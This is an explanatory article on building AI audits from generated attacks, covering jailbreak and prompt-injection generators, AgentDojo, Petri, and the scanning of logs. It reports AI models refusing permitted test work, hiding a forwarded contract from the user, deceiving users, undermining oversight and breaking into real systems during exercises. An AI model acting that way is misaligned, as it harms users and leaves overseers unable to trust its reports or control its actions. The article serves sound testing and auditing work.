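# Automated adversarial testing as a source of data for AI audits, and how well it stands in for real attacks

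## What an audit built on generated attacks is

An audit of an AI system, by its developer or by outsiders, examines how the system behaves and whether it follows its rules. Auditors often produce the records they work from. Software or a second AI model attacks the system, one program records what happens, and another picks out the failures from the records. The result is a list of failures or a percentage. It is much harder to establish how well that percentage reflects what hostile people would achieve against the same system in public use.

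The system under test is the *target*. It may be a language model on its own (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) or a product built on one. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner bodies, distinguishes chatbots from agents. A chatbot holds a conversation and answers requests, while an agent uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, runs in a loop, and works out for itself how to reach a goal.

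A *generated attack* is an adversarial input that software or an AI model writes for a test. *Real attack traffic* is the adversarial input that a system in use receives from people or programs pursuing their own ends. Both include two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get the model to do what its rules forbid. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task.

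The *log*, or transcript, is the full record of one run. It contains the instructions, the messages, the model's tool calls and their results, details such as times and error codes, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. A *scanner* is any function that reads a log and returns a structured finding. It can be a phrase search or a language model with a page of instructions. A *judge* is a scanner that decides whether an attack succeeded or scores how badly the target behaved.

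### One run from end to end

Suppose a company hires an auditor before launching an AI assistant that reads and sends email for its customers. The auditor first writes down a *threat model*: who attacks, with what goals, means and knowledge, and what counts as success. Here the attacker is a stranger who knows the customer's email address and can send one message. He cannot see the assistant's instructions. He succeeds if the assistant sends a draft contract from the customer's mailbox to an address he controls.

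The auditor then builds a mock mailbox containing twenty messages and the contract. Nineteen messages are ordinary. An attack-writing model produces the other, which reads like a delivery notice but further down contains an instruction to forward the contract. In more elaborate audits, an *auditor model* plays both the user and the surroundings, improvising from a *seed instruction*, a short description of the scenario. A script is enough here because the user makes only one request, for a summary of the inbox.

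The assistant lists the messages and opens each one. The text of the delivery notice enters the model's input alongside the customer's request, and the model has to work out from content and context which sentences carry the customer's authority. In this run it gets that wrong. It calls the forwarding tool to send the contract to the stranger's address, and the tool returns a confirmation. It then writes a summary of the twenty messages that leaves out the forwarding. A customer who saw only the summary would not know the contract had been sent, but the log contains the call, the address, the attachment and the confirmation.

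Two scanners check the log. The first, a text search, finds the stranger's address in the recipient field of an outgoing message. The second, a language model acting as a judge, compares the whole log with the auditor's definition of success. It records that the attack succeeded, that the file was sent and that the customer was not warned, and it cites the step where it happened. The auditor repeats the test with other messages and mailboxes. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met, under a stated rule for counting attempts.

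The audit could have recorded the wrong result if the assistant had behaved slightly differently. If it had left the contract alone and warned the customer, quoting the suspicious address, a crude search of the whole log for that address would have reported a failure that never happened. If it had pasted the contract's text into a reply, a search for the attachment would have missed a real leak. If it had stopped after the first ten messages, the run would have counted as a success for the defence even though the assistant never reached the attack.

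Auditors can find such cases by reading the logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates, the Institute's usual measure of how well agents perform, can "flatten important nuances" when reported alone. Dubois and colleagues treat whether an evaluation worked as intended as a separate research question, and they give an example of one that did not fully do so. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, researchers discovered only afterwards that error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". The path gave the model a clue that it was being tested. A model's recognition of this, stated or not, is called *evaluation awareness*. A target with such a clue may behave differently from one that believes the mailbox is real.

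The steps from attack to finding are only part of a full engagement. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, sets out eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation.

### Why auditors generate their attacks

Before launch the email company has no customers, so nobody has attacked its product. Waiting for the first attackers can be harmful. Microsoft, for example, took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 Twitter followers.

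After launch, logs of real use exist, but they contain other people's correspondence. Dubois and colleagues list removing sensitive and personal information as a step in preparing logs for analysis. For an email assistant, this could remove much of what the auditor needs to see. An outside auditor may get no access to the logs at all.

Even with full access, attacks are hard to find. Suppose that one message in 100,000 carries a planted instruction. An auditor who read 10,000 messages at random would find no attacks about nine times in ten. The usual remedy for rare cases is to sample them more heavily. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which make up 5% of conversations but matter a great deal to the assessment. To sample attacks more heavily, someone first has to know which messages are attacks. Real attacks arrive without labels, and the successful ones draw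 little attention, as in the invented run.

Generated attacks avoid these difficulties. The auditor knows which message carries the instruction and where the contract should have stayed, so each log comes with a known attack to check the scanner against. He can also run the same attack again after the company has changed its product. The drawback is that the auditor, or the software he picked, chose the attacks.

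### Where the method comes from

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to American military simulations of the 1960s, used to anticipate Soviet threats. Security testers later applied it to computer systems. When researchers began to red-team language models, people wrote the attacks by hand, which was slow and expensive and limited how many different failures they could find.

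Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write attacks on a chatbot. The chatbot was built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Another instance of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model that the team had trained to recognise offensive replies classified the answers. The questions, the chatbot and the classifier correspond to the attack, the target and the judge in a present-day audit.

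In the simplest version, the attacking model continued a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures without any handwritten tests. The team then improved the attacker by showing it earlier successes as examples, training it on them, and finally applying reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewarded it for questions whose replies the classifier rated offensive. In its most aggressive setting, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions had become repetitive. Of these, 78% contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

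Perez and colleagues compared these questions with 2,598 that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. With a milder setting, the reinforcement-learning attacker produced questions as difficult and varied as the human ones. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simplest version. The team took this as a sign that people and models probe different weaknesses, and recommended automated attacks as a complement to manual ones.

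Later the same year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 recorded attacks for others to study. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. A result for one model therefore does not carry over to a larger one or one trained differently.

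### Three uses of the same logs

Auditors use logs of generated attacks to find out whether a system can fail in a particular way, how often it will fail under real attack, and whether a scanner would catch a real attack. A set of logs can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

One log is enough to show that the email assistant *can* leak a contract, even if no real attacker has ever written such a message, provided that the judge assessed the log correctly and the attack lay within the threat model. Generated attacks are most useful for showing that a failure is possible. They are much weaker evidence of safety, since a thousand failed attacks do not show that the assistant cannot leak. Perez and colleagues describe a clean result as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", which means on inputs of the kind the attacking model happened to produce.

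To estimate *how often* the assistant will leak, a test must resemble real attacks in their mix, skill and persistence. Suppose each kind of attack makes up a share q of real attacks and succeeds with probability f. The real failure rate per attack is then the sum of q × f over all kinds. An audit measures the same sum with the auditor's own shares in place of q. If crude attacks on the assistant work 2% of the time and tailored ones 40%, an auditor who tests equal numbers of each will report a failure rate of 21%. If real attacks are 95% crude and 5% tailored, the real rate is 3.9%. Both figures are correct for their own mix, but neither gives the number of leaks per month, which also depends on how many attacks arrive. The effect also appears in the Gopher experiment, where the same chatbot failed 3.7% or over 40% of the time depending on which attacker wrote the questions.

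Whether the *scanner* would catch a real attack depends less on the target than on how closely the logs, including the harmless ones, resemble those of live use. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On a test set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, it raises about 455 alarms, of which 450 are correct. On a million live messages that include ten attacks, it raises about 10,000 alarms, of which nine are correct. The 90% rate may also not hold for real attacks if the scanner learned to recognise habits of the attack-writing model that real attackers don't share. For example, a search for the word "invisible" would have flagged more than three quarters of the strongest Gopher attacks but would have been useless against almost any other attacker.

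### Legal demand for such evidence

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially. Under Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must evaluate their models with standardised and state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

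Recital 114 of the Act, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that providers should evaluate their models, particularly before first placing them on the market, and that the testing may be internal or independent, so they need not hire an outside auditor. Article 55(1)(a) also doesn't specify who or what must write the attacks, or set a maximum success rate for them. A developer could therefore comply using generated attacks, human testers or both.

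The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this duty under Article 55. The regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but its thirteenth recital says that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence.

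Illinois, by contrast, requires an audit without naming a test. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the state as the first to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than that description suggests. It requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer is large if it had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year and has a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

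Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The framework has to describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses third parties to check whether the safeguards work. Section 10 doesn't mention adversarial testing, but the developer must follow its own framework, so if the framework promises to attack the model before release, the auditor has to verify that this was done. The auditor may see unredacted versions of all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Records of generated attacks would then serve as proof that the developer ran the tests it had promised. The Act does not require the auditor to determine whether those tests resemble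 real attacks.

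## How attacks are generated and run

The audit of the email assistant needed only one planted message and a short script. Auditors who want hundreds or thousands of attacks choose among four kinds of generator: a library of ready-made prompts, a model that revises its attack after each reply, a test that plants a second task in an agent's environment, and an auditor model that writes the whole scenario. Each kind produces many attacks of some types and very few of others, and the logs include only the attacks it produces.

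### Prompt libraries and automatic rewordings

The simplest generator uses prompts that people wrote or collected beforehand. garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, works this way. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, presents it as a first test for developers who have just built an internal chatbot and want to check it on hardware they already own. *garak* (2024) compares the design to Nmap, which finds machines on a network by sending out data packets and analysing the responses.

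The user points garak at a language model or any other program that holds a dialogue. Components called probes send prompts, and others called buffs alter the prompts on the way, for instance by paraphrasing them. Detectors, which are scanners in the sense defined above, analyse the replies. A harness selects the probes and passes the replies to the right detectors. In this basic arrangement, the replies do not affect later prompts. The log consists of many short records, each with a prompt, a reply and a verdict.

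PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, also combines prompts, rewordings and scoring, but it leaves more of the assembly to the user. According to Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, it can also convert prompts into audio, images or video and run attacks over several turns. Their firm, Dreadnode, offers a rival platform with more than 450 rewordings, some of which come from PyRIT. Some rewordings follow a fixed rule, such as a change of encoding, which makes them fast and repeatable. Others need a language model, for example to translate a request into a language with little training data or to place it inside a role-play, and these read more naturally. There are so many rewordings because developers train models to refuse mainly in ordinary English, so a model may refuse a plain request but answer the same request when it is encoded or translated.

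A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so auditors run each one repeatedly. Running five versions of 200 library prompts ten times each produces 10,000 records, but they come from only 200 ideas, all devised before the test began. Libraries therefore over-represent published tricks, single messages and strange encodings. They miss attacks that depend on an earlier conversation or a particular product, such as one aimed at the email assistant's forwarding tool. Developers can also read public libraries and may have trained the target to refuse those prompts. But because the prompts stay the same, a library is well suited to checking whether a new version of a product is worse than the old one.

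### Attacker models that revise their attempts

The auditor gives an attacker model a goal in ordinary language, such as obtaining a convincing phishing email, and supplies the target, a judge and a limit on attempts. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores how fully the reply meets the goal. The attacker reads the reply and the score and tries again, until the score passes a threshold or the attempts run out.

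Methods differ in how they organise the attempts. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) improves a prompt step by step. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores several versions at once. In each of up to d rounds, it writes b variants of every prompt it has kept, then keeps the best w. That takes at most b × w × d queries to the target, or 120 if b is 3, w is 4 and d is 10. Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP) links the attempts in a graph instead of a tree. Crescendo uses a single conversation that starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden one.

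All of these attacks only exchange text with the target, so an auditor can use them on a finished product. Other attacks use the model's parameters to calculate which strings of characters make a harmful reply more likely. An outside auditor of a closed model has no access to the parameters, but Dheekonda and colleagues note that strings found on one model can also work on others.

The log of an attacker model contains every attempt with its score, so one successful attack may come with dozens of failures. These logs contain many persistent, fluent attacks on a single goal. They also overrepresent attacks that the judge scores too highly, because the attacker keeps revising towards a high score. The search can also become narrow, as it did with the strongest Gopher attacker. Rainbow Teaming, a later method, is meant to prevent this by searching for variety as well as success.

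In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says that skilled people still do better than attacker models at long-term planning, context-dependent social engineering, finding new exploit chains, and attacking kinds of systems that few have attacked before.

### Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout

Someone still has to choose the attack method, configure it and collect the results. Dreadnode gave this work to an orchestrating agent, an AI model that takes a request in plain language, writes and runs the attack program, and records the findings. Dheekonda and colleagues tested it on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals covering harmful content and biased output. The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual attempts, in about three hours without anyone writing code. The platform recorded every prompt, reply, rewording and score, and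 reported an attack success rate of 85%.

That figure includes many attacks that most readers would not count as successes. The platform reported 573 findings from 674 attacks (85%), but the study lists only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals. At least 152 findings must therefore come from attacks that the target refused. The platform rated the same number of findings as low severity, with scores from 0.3 up to 0.5, so it apparently counted weak scores as findings even where it recorded a refusal. Counting only full jailbreaks would give a success rate of 59.5%.

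The comparison between methods is also hard to interpret. The study gives success rates of 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP. These cannot average 85%, so they cannot be shares of the same 674 attacks. They may be shares of goals instead. Three methods, five rewording settings and 68 goals would make 1,020 combinations, so if each attack was one combination, some goals were not tested with every method and rewording. The number of attempts is more informative. TAP needed 25.4 per goal on average, Crescendo 9.4 and GAP 8.6. Rewording was often unnecessary, as unaltered prompts had a success rate of 80%, compared with 75% for encoded prompts and 100% for role-play.

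One model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that orchestrating models sometimes refuse to write a legitimate test because they classify the operator's aim as harmful. Strongly safety-trained models do this on subjects such as self-harm or weapons of mass destruction, so the team chose Kimi. Such refusals can mislead an auditor because, if the agent never writes attacks on a subject, the log contains no failures there and the target may look safe.

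The result is little evidence about stronger systems. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, with 17 billion parameters by the paper's count. The test used three of the platform's more than 45 attack methods, and the team says a comprehensive assessment takes days. The test also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with that of human experts. The study is better evidence of speed, since one operator can now produce more attacks in an afternoon than he can read.

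### Planted tasks for agents

Jailbreak generators are of limited use for the email assistant, because the customer does not want to attack it. Tests of indirect prompt injection instead pair an ordinary request from the user with a task that an attacker has planted. AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, does this in four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a bank; a travel-booking service; and the messaging service Slack.

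In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), each setting holds data that the agent's tools can read and change, and has marked places, such as the body of an email, where text from outsiders would naturally appear. For each run, the program takes a user task, such as summarising unread messages, and an injection task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. It writes the attack into a marked place and gives the agent the user's request. The agent then calls tools until it finishes.

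The log contains the request, the tool calls and their results, including the planted text. A short program then checks what has changed, for example whether an email went out or money moved, so no language model has to judge success. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports testing 13 models from six providers this way in all four settings, with the same success checks for each.

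Pairing user tasks with planted ones produces many test cases from a few tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) started with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, or about 6.5 planted tasks for each user task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports more than 900 pairings, presumably in a later version. The cases are not independent, because the same planted task is paired with many user tasks.

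AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as if the user had asked for it. If the agent still cannot complete the task, it lacks the skill, and a failed injection is not evidence that it resists attacks. A more capable successor might follow the same injected message and succeed. An auditor who skips this check could wrongly record the less capable model as safer.

Tests of this type produce too many clear-cut goals that a program can verify, such as a payment to a certain account. They tend to miss subtler damage, such as a summary that plays down a customer's complaint. The attack texts can also be crude. *AgentDojo* describes its own as "relatively simple" and proposes adding images and more sophisticated attacks. In other respects, the tests favour the attacker. *AgentDojo* suggests limiting the length and format of injections to match what real adversaries can do. The auditor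 can also put the text where the agent will probably read it, whereas a real attacker has to find a way to get it there.

### Auditor models and Petri

People built AgentDojo's bank and mailbox in advance, whereas an auditor model invents the surroundings as it goes along. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool for running auditor models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports finding deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. In some scenarios a hostile user tries to obtain harmful help, and only these are generated attacks in the strict sense. In others the target faces a temptation or a conflict of interest without being attacked.

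A run starts with a seed instruction, often no longer than a paragraph. In one example, the auditor model plays a user who is entering a manic episode without realizing it and wants support for a destructive plan. Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, follows this example through a run in *Petri Concepts*.

The auditor model first writes the target's system message, the standing instructions that a developer normally supplies. It then defines any tools the scenario requires and sends the user's first message. After each reply from the target, the auditor model writes the next user message or makes up the results of any tool calls. No real code runs, so if the target asks to open a file, the auditor model invents the contents. The exchange continues until the auditor model ends it or reaches a limit, which is 30 turns by default. The target sees its system message, the conversation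 and the tools, but not the seed or the auditor model's reasoning.

The auditor model can also *roll back* the conversation to an earlier point. This removes the later messages from the target's context but not from the auditor model's. If the target urges the manic user to talk to someone he trusts, the auditor model can go back, leave out the most alarming detail and test whether the target now helps. Each rollback opens a new branch, so one log may hold several conversations that share a beginning. A real user can imitate this by starting a new chat, but someone attacking another person's email assistant cannot roll it back after it has warned its owner.

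In a *prefill*, the auditor model writes the opening of the target's reply, and the target continues from there. Users of an ordinary chatbot normally cannot do this. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the function as off by default because many leading models no longer allow it.

When the run ends, a judge model reads the log, which marks the branches on a single timeline. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user or encouraging a delusion, and cites the messages behind each score. The first release had 36 dimensions and the current version has 38. Some of the current ones assess the audit itself: whether the auditor model set up a valid scenario, whether the conversation repeated itself, and how plausible the situation looked. Meridian Labs advises users to check these first, since a low score for deception means little if the target never had an occasion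 to deceive.

Judges can also refuse to score a conversation. According to Meridian Labs, Petri has kept the logs of these conversations since version 3.0.6, but leaves them unscored. If judges mainly refuse to score the most harmful conversations, an average over the remaining logs will make the target's behavior look better than it was.

### What Petri's first release found

Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge. Each auditor ran every seed against each target, producing 555 logs per target, and all five judges scored every log, producing 2,775 sets of scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both now superseded, were roughly tied as the best behaved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most often.

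Anthropic warned that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds do not try to provoke the behaviour in question. If ten of the 111 seeds tempt a target to deceive and it does so every time, its deception rate is 9%. Adding 70 seeds on other subjects lowers the rate to 5.5%, although the model has not changed. Scores can show that one model deceives more than another on the same seeds, but not how often either would deceive the public.

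Technical faults also affected some of the comparisons. Kimi K2 and another open model, GPT-OSS 120B, often made malformed tool calls when Anthropic accessed them through an outside service, which made their results harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as auditor, mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of its logs.

The choice of seeds limits what Petri can find. Anthropic reports that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variants of one that a person has written. Vague seeds lead to unconvincing situations. Naming the behaviour being tested helps the auditor model focus on it, but may also lead the auditor to push the target towards that behaviour. Petri automates most of the labour, but somebody still has to think of the failure first. It also misses scenarios that need specialised knowledge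 or the exact output of complex software, which the auditor model cannot reliably make up.

Petri generates too many dramatic situations, and models may react to the drama itself. In whistleblowing tests, the target model worked inside a fictional company and found signs of wrongdoing in its files. Some models tried to alert outsiders even when the company was only releasing clean water into the ocean and its documents stated that this was safe. Anthropic concluded that models respond partly to the structure of the story.

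The simulated users also have a recognisable style. Anthropic compared their messages with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The auditor models asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often, despite instructions to write in lower case with uneven spelling and punctuation.

### Later versions and the move to Meridian Labs

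Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. The new seeds include scenarios in which several AI agents collude. A new filter sends implausible moves by the auditor model back for rewriting. Anthropic also made the opportunities for misconduct less conspicuous, and some targets then overlooked them. Running all the seeds takes a few hours.

Version 3.0 of Petri separated the auditor from the target, so users can change either without rebuilding the other. The auditor model now sends commands through a channel, and the target receives them as ordinary events in a conversation. This makes it easier to replace a bare model with a complete agent. An add-on called Dish does this for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, each agent keeps the system message and tools it has in normal use, whereas in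 ordinary Petri the auditor model would write them. Bloom, a separate tool that now works with Petri, generates many tests of one chosen behaviour.

With this version, Anthropic transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs so that the industry would regard the results as neutral. Neutrality was a reasonable concern because, in announcing the first release, Anthropic had ranked its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5, on a test it had designed itself. Using several companies' models as judges reduced this concern, but Anthropic still influenced the scenarios and scoring rules. Meridian Labs now controls later changes, although the current tool still builds on Anthropic's work. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, whose red team works on the tool with Meridian Labs, uses it to examine whether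 models would sabotage AI research.

### Simulated, sandboxed and live tools

In ordinary Petri runs, the auditor model simulates the tools by writing every result. An auditor can set up almost any situation within minutes, but the invented results may contradict one another. AgentDojo's tools are working code that runs on mock data. If the agent transfers money, the balance changes and stays changed, and the checking program can read it. However, somebody has to build every account and tool beforehand.

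Dish combines the two approaches. It runs the coding agent's real software, with its real tool definitions, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The auditor model intercepts most of the agent's tool calls and invents the results, but tools for planning and bookkeeping actually run.

Connecting the agent to live systems avoids invented results, but its mistakes can then do real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and Anthropic discovered the breaches only when it reviewed 141,006 past runs.

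### Model, API or finished product

The models in those exercises had their usual safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers. Anthropic says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the same model would pass or fail depending on whether the safeguards were on, and a report that gives only the model's name omits that information.

Testing a model without filters shows what its training achieves. For an open model such as Llama Scout, this is also a realistic test, because an attacker can download the model and run it where no provider can interfere. Many audits, including those in Petri's first release and Dreadnode's study, instead go through an API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model. An API provider may add its own filters, and an auditor who sees only a refusal may not know whether it came from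 the model or a filter.

A finished product has parts besides the model, which can make attacks harder or easier. The email company might require the customer's confirmation before the assistant writes to a new address, which would stop the theft of the contract even if the model obeyed the planted message. But the model can leak the contract only because it has access to the mailbox, and every other tool the company connects gives an attacker something else to misuse.

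Providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests, as Meridian Labs warns Petri's users. Dreadnode's agent made about 43 attempts a minute for three hours, which might get an ordinary customer blocked. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes up to 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure also carries a 10% chance of losing the account, that falls to 33%. An auditor whose account is exempt from blocking would measure the 64%, which an attacker with unlimited new accounts could also expect.

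## How the logs are scanned

Auditors rely on scanners to read most of their logs. A scanner's errors carry over into every figure auditors calculate from its findings, so they have to test the scanners as well as the target.

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for scanning logs, built by the UK AI Security Institute with Meridian Labs. According to the Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can analyse thousands of logs in parallel. It comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, evaluation awareness and calls to unavailable tools, and users can write their own. Dubois and colleagues use it to illustrate a seven-step procedure.

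### The seven steps

Their guide uses one case throughout. Researchers tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. They ran each exercise ten times, and the agents did worse than expected.

The first step is to decide what the analysis is for. Here the researchers wanted to know whether something other than a lack of skill had lowered the scores. The second step is to put the logs in a database, standardise their fields and filter out empty or incomplete runs. An auditor of attacks should be careful with that filter, because an attack may have cut a run short.

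The third step is to read some of the logs. The guide recommends sampling logs of different lengths and from each score category, along with any that ended suspiciously early. In the low-scoring Cybench runs, the researchers found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The fourth step is to narrow the general question to one that can be checked by scanning the logs for specific signals. The researchers narrowed "Can we trust this test?" to "Did the agents fail because they refused?"

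In the fifth step, the researchers built the scanner, which first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". This missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. The researchers replaced the keyword search with a language model that sorted each log into one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal in which it never tries. At first the scanner model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to clarify the task.

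The sixth step compares the scanner with human labels. On 400 logs, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused at all. F1 combines the share of real cases that a scanner finds (its *sensitivity*, or recall) with the share of the cases it flags that are correct (its *precision*), and a perfect scanner scores 1. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner model but attributes the score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. While checking the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and blamed an unsolvable exercise or a faulty machine. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same labelled logs again. A scanner tends to score better on logs that were used to correct it, so a fresh set would have been a fairer test.

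The last step is to use the results to flag individual runs or compute statistics. Cybench counted each model's refusals, which made it possible to rerun the affected exercises.

### A scanner for the email assistant

Suppose the auditor of the email assistant has run 1,000 attacks. The auditor gives the scanner the whole log, including every tool call and its result, along with facts that the log does not label: which message carried the attack, which address belongs to the stranger, and what the contract says. The scanner then checks whether the assistant sent any part of the contract to the stranger's address.

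A bare yes or no would put very different runs into the same category, so the scanner fills in several fields.

| Field | Possible values | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A few sentences citing message numbers | Lets a person check the verdict |
| Attack read | Yes, no | Separates resistance from never having opened the message |
| Contract sent | All, part, none | Records whether the attacker reached his goal |
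| Customer warned | Before sending, afterwards, never | Identifies leaks that the customer would not notice |
| Tool fault | Yes, no | Identifies runs in which the assistant could not have sent anything |
| Confidence | High, medium, low | Selects unclear logs for human review |

The explanation comes before the grade because Dubois and colleagues found that order useful. They also recommend requiring citations, since scanner models sometimes report content that is not in the log. The auditor has to define each value. For example, if the assistant calls the forwarding tool and the mail server rejects the message, the contract has not leaked, but the model has still obeyed the stranger. Unless the definitions cover that case, the scanner and the human labellers will each decide how to record it.

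One careful person can label whether the contract left the mailbox. Deciding whether a vague remark such as "one message looked odd" counts as a warning takes judgement, so at least two people should label that field, without seeing the scanner's answers.

The choice of logs for this check affects the result. Suppose the scanner flags 100 of the 1,000 logs as containing a leak. The labellers read 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. They confirm 45 of the flagged leaks and find one that the scanner missed. The scanner therefore found 45 of the 46 leaks in the sample, or 98%. But each unflagged log they read represents 18 in the full set, so the best estimate is 90 leaks found and 18 missed, a sensitivity of 83%. This estimate is uncertain because, with one miss in 50, the number of missed leaks could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 95.

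### Text searches, language models and how much to read

A text search takes little compute, gives the same result every time and makes it clear why a log was flagged. It works well for anything with a fixed form, such as a recipient's address or the error "command not found". It fails when the same behaviour can take many forms, as the Cybench refusals did.

A language model can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it makes errors of its own. Dubois and colleagues report that scanner models may decline to analyse a log, cluster their scores around particular values, or favour long answers and answers from models similar to themselves. They advise revalidating the whole scanner whenever its model changes.

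*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) shows how much the choice of scanning model can matter. The scanner checks whether a model's written reasoning fits the answer that follows. Santano tested it on 60 labelled logs, about half of them altered by hand to introduce a mismatch. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return output in the required format. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned valid output but missed many of the subtler mismatches. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71, but it put none of the five logs with self-contradictory reasoning in the right category. Its precision and recall are probably somewhat inflated, because Santano used the same 60 logs to choose the model.

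An auditor must also decide how much of a log the scanner reads at once. A single tool call is enough to show that a file went to the wrong address, but the scanner needs the whole log to tell whether the assistant warned the customer, or whether a model that refused at first complied later. Language models tend to overlook details in the middle of long texts, though, so a scanner that reads the whole log at once may miss an important call.

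For the email assistant, the auditor can combine a text search, which checks the recipient of every outgoing message, with a language model, which reads the whole log to fill in the other fields. When their results differ on whether there was a leak, a person reads the log. This review would catch both the crude search's false alarm over a quoted address and a forwarding call that the language model missed.

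### Failures that scanners miss

Some scanners miss failures because they read the wrong part of the log. The keyword scanner in the guide searched only the agent's messages. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 6,390 logs in which one model refused about 30% of its tasks through the tool for submitting answers. A scanner that read only the email assistant's summary of the inbox would likewise miss the forwarded contract.

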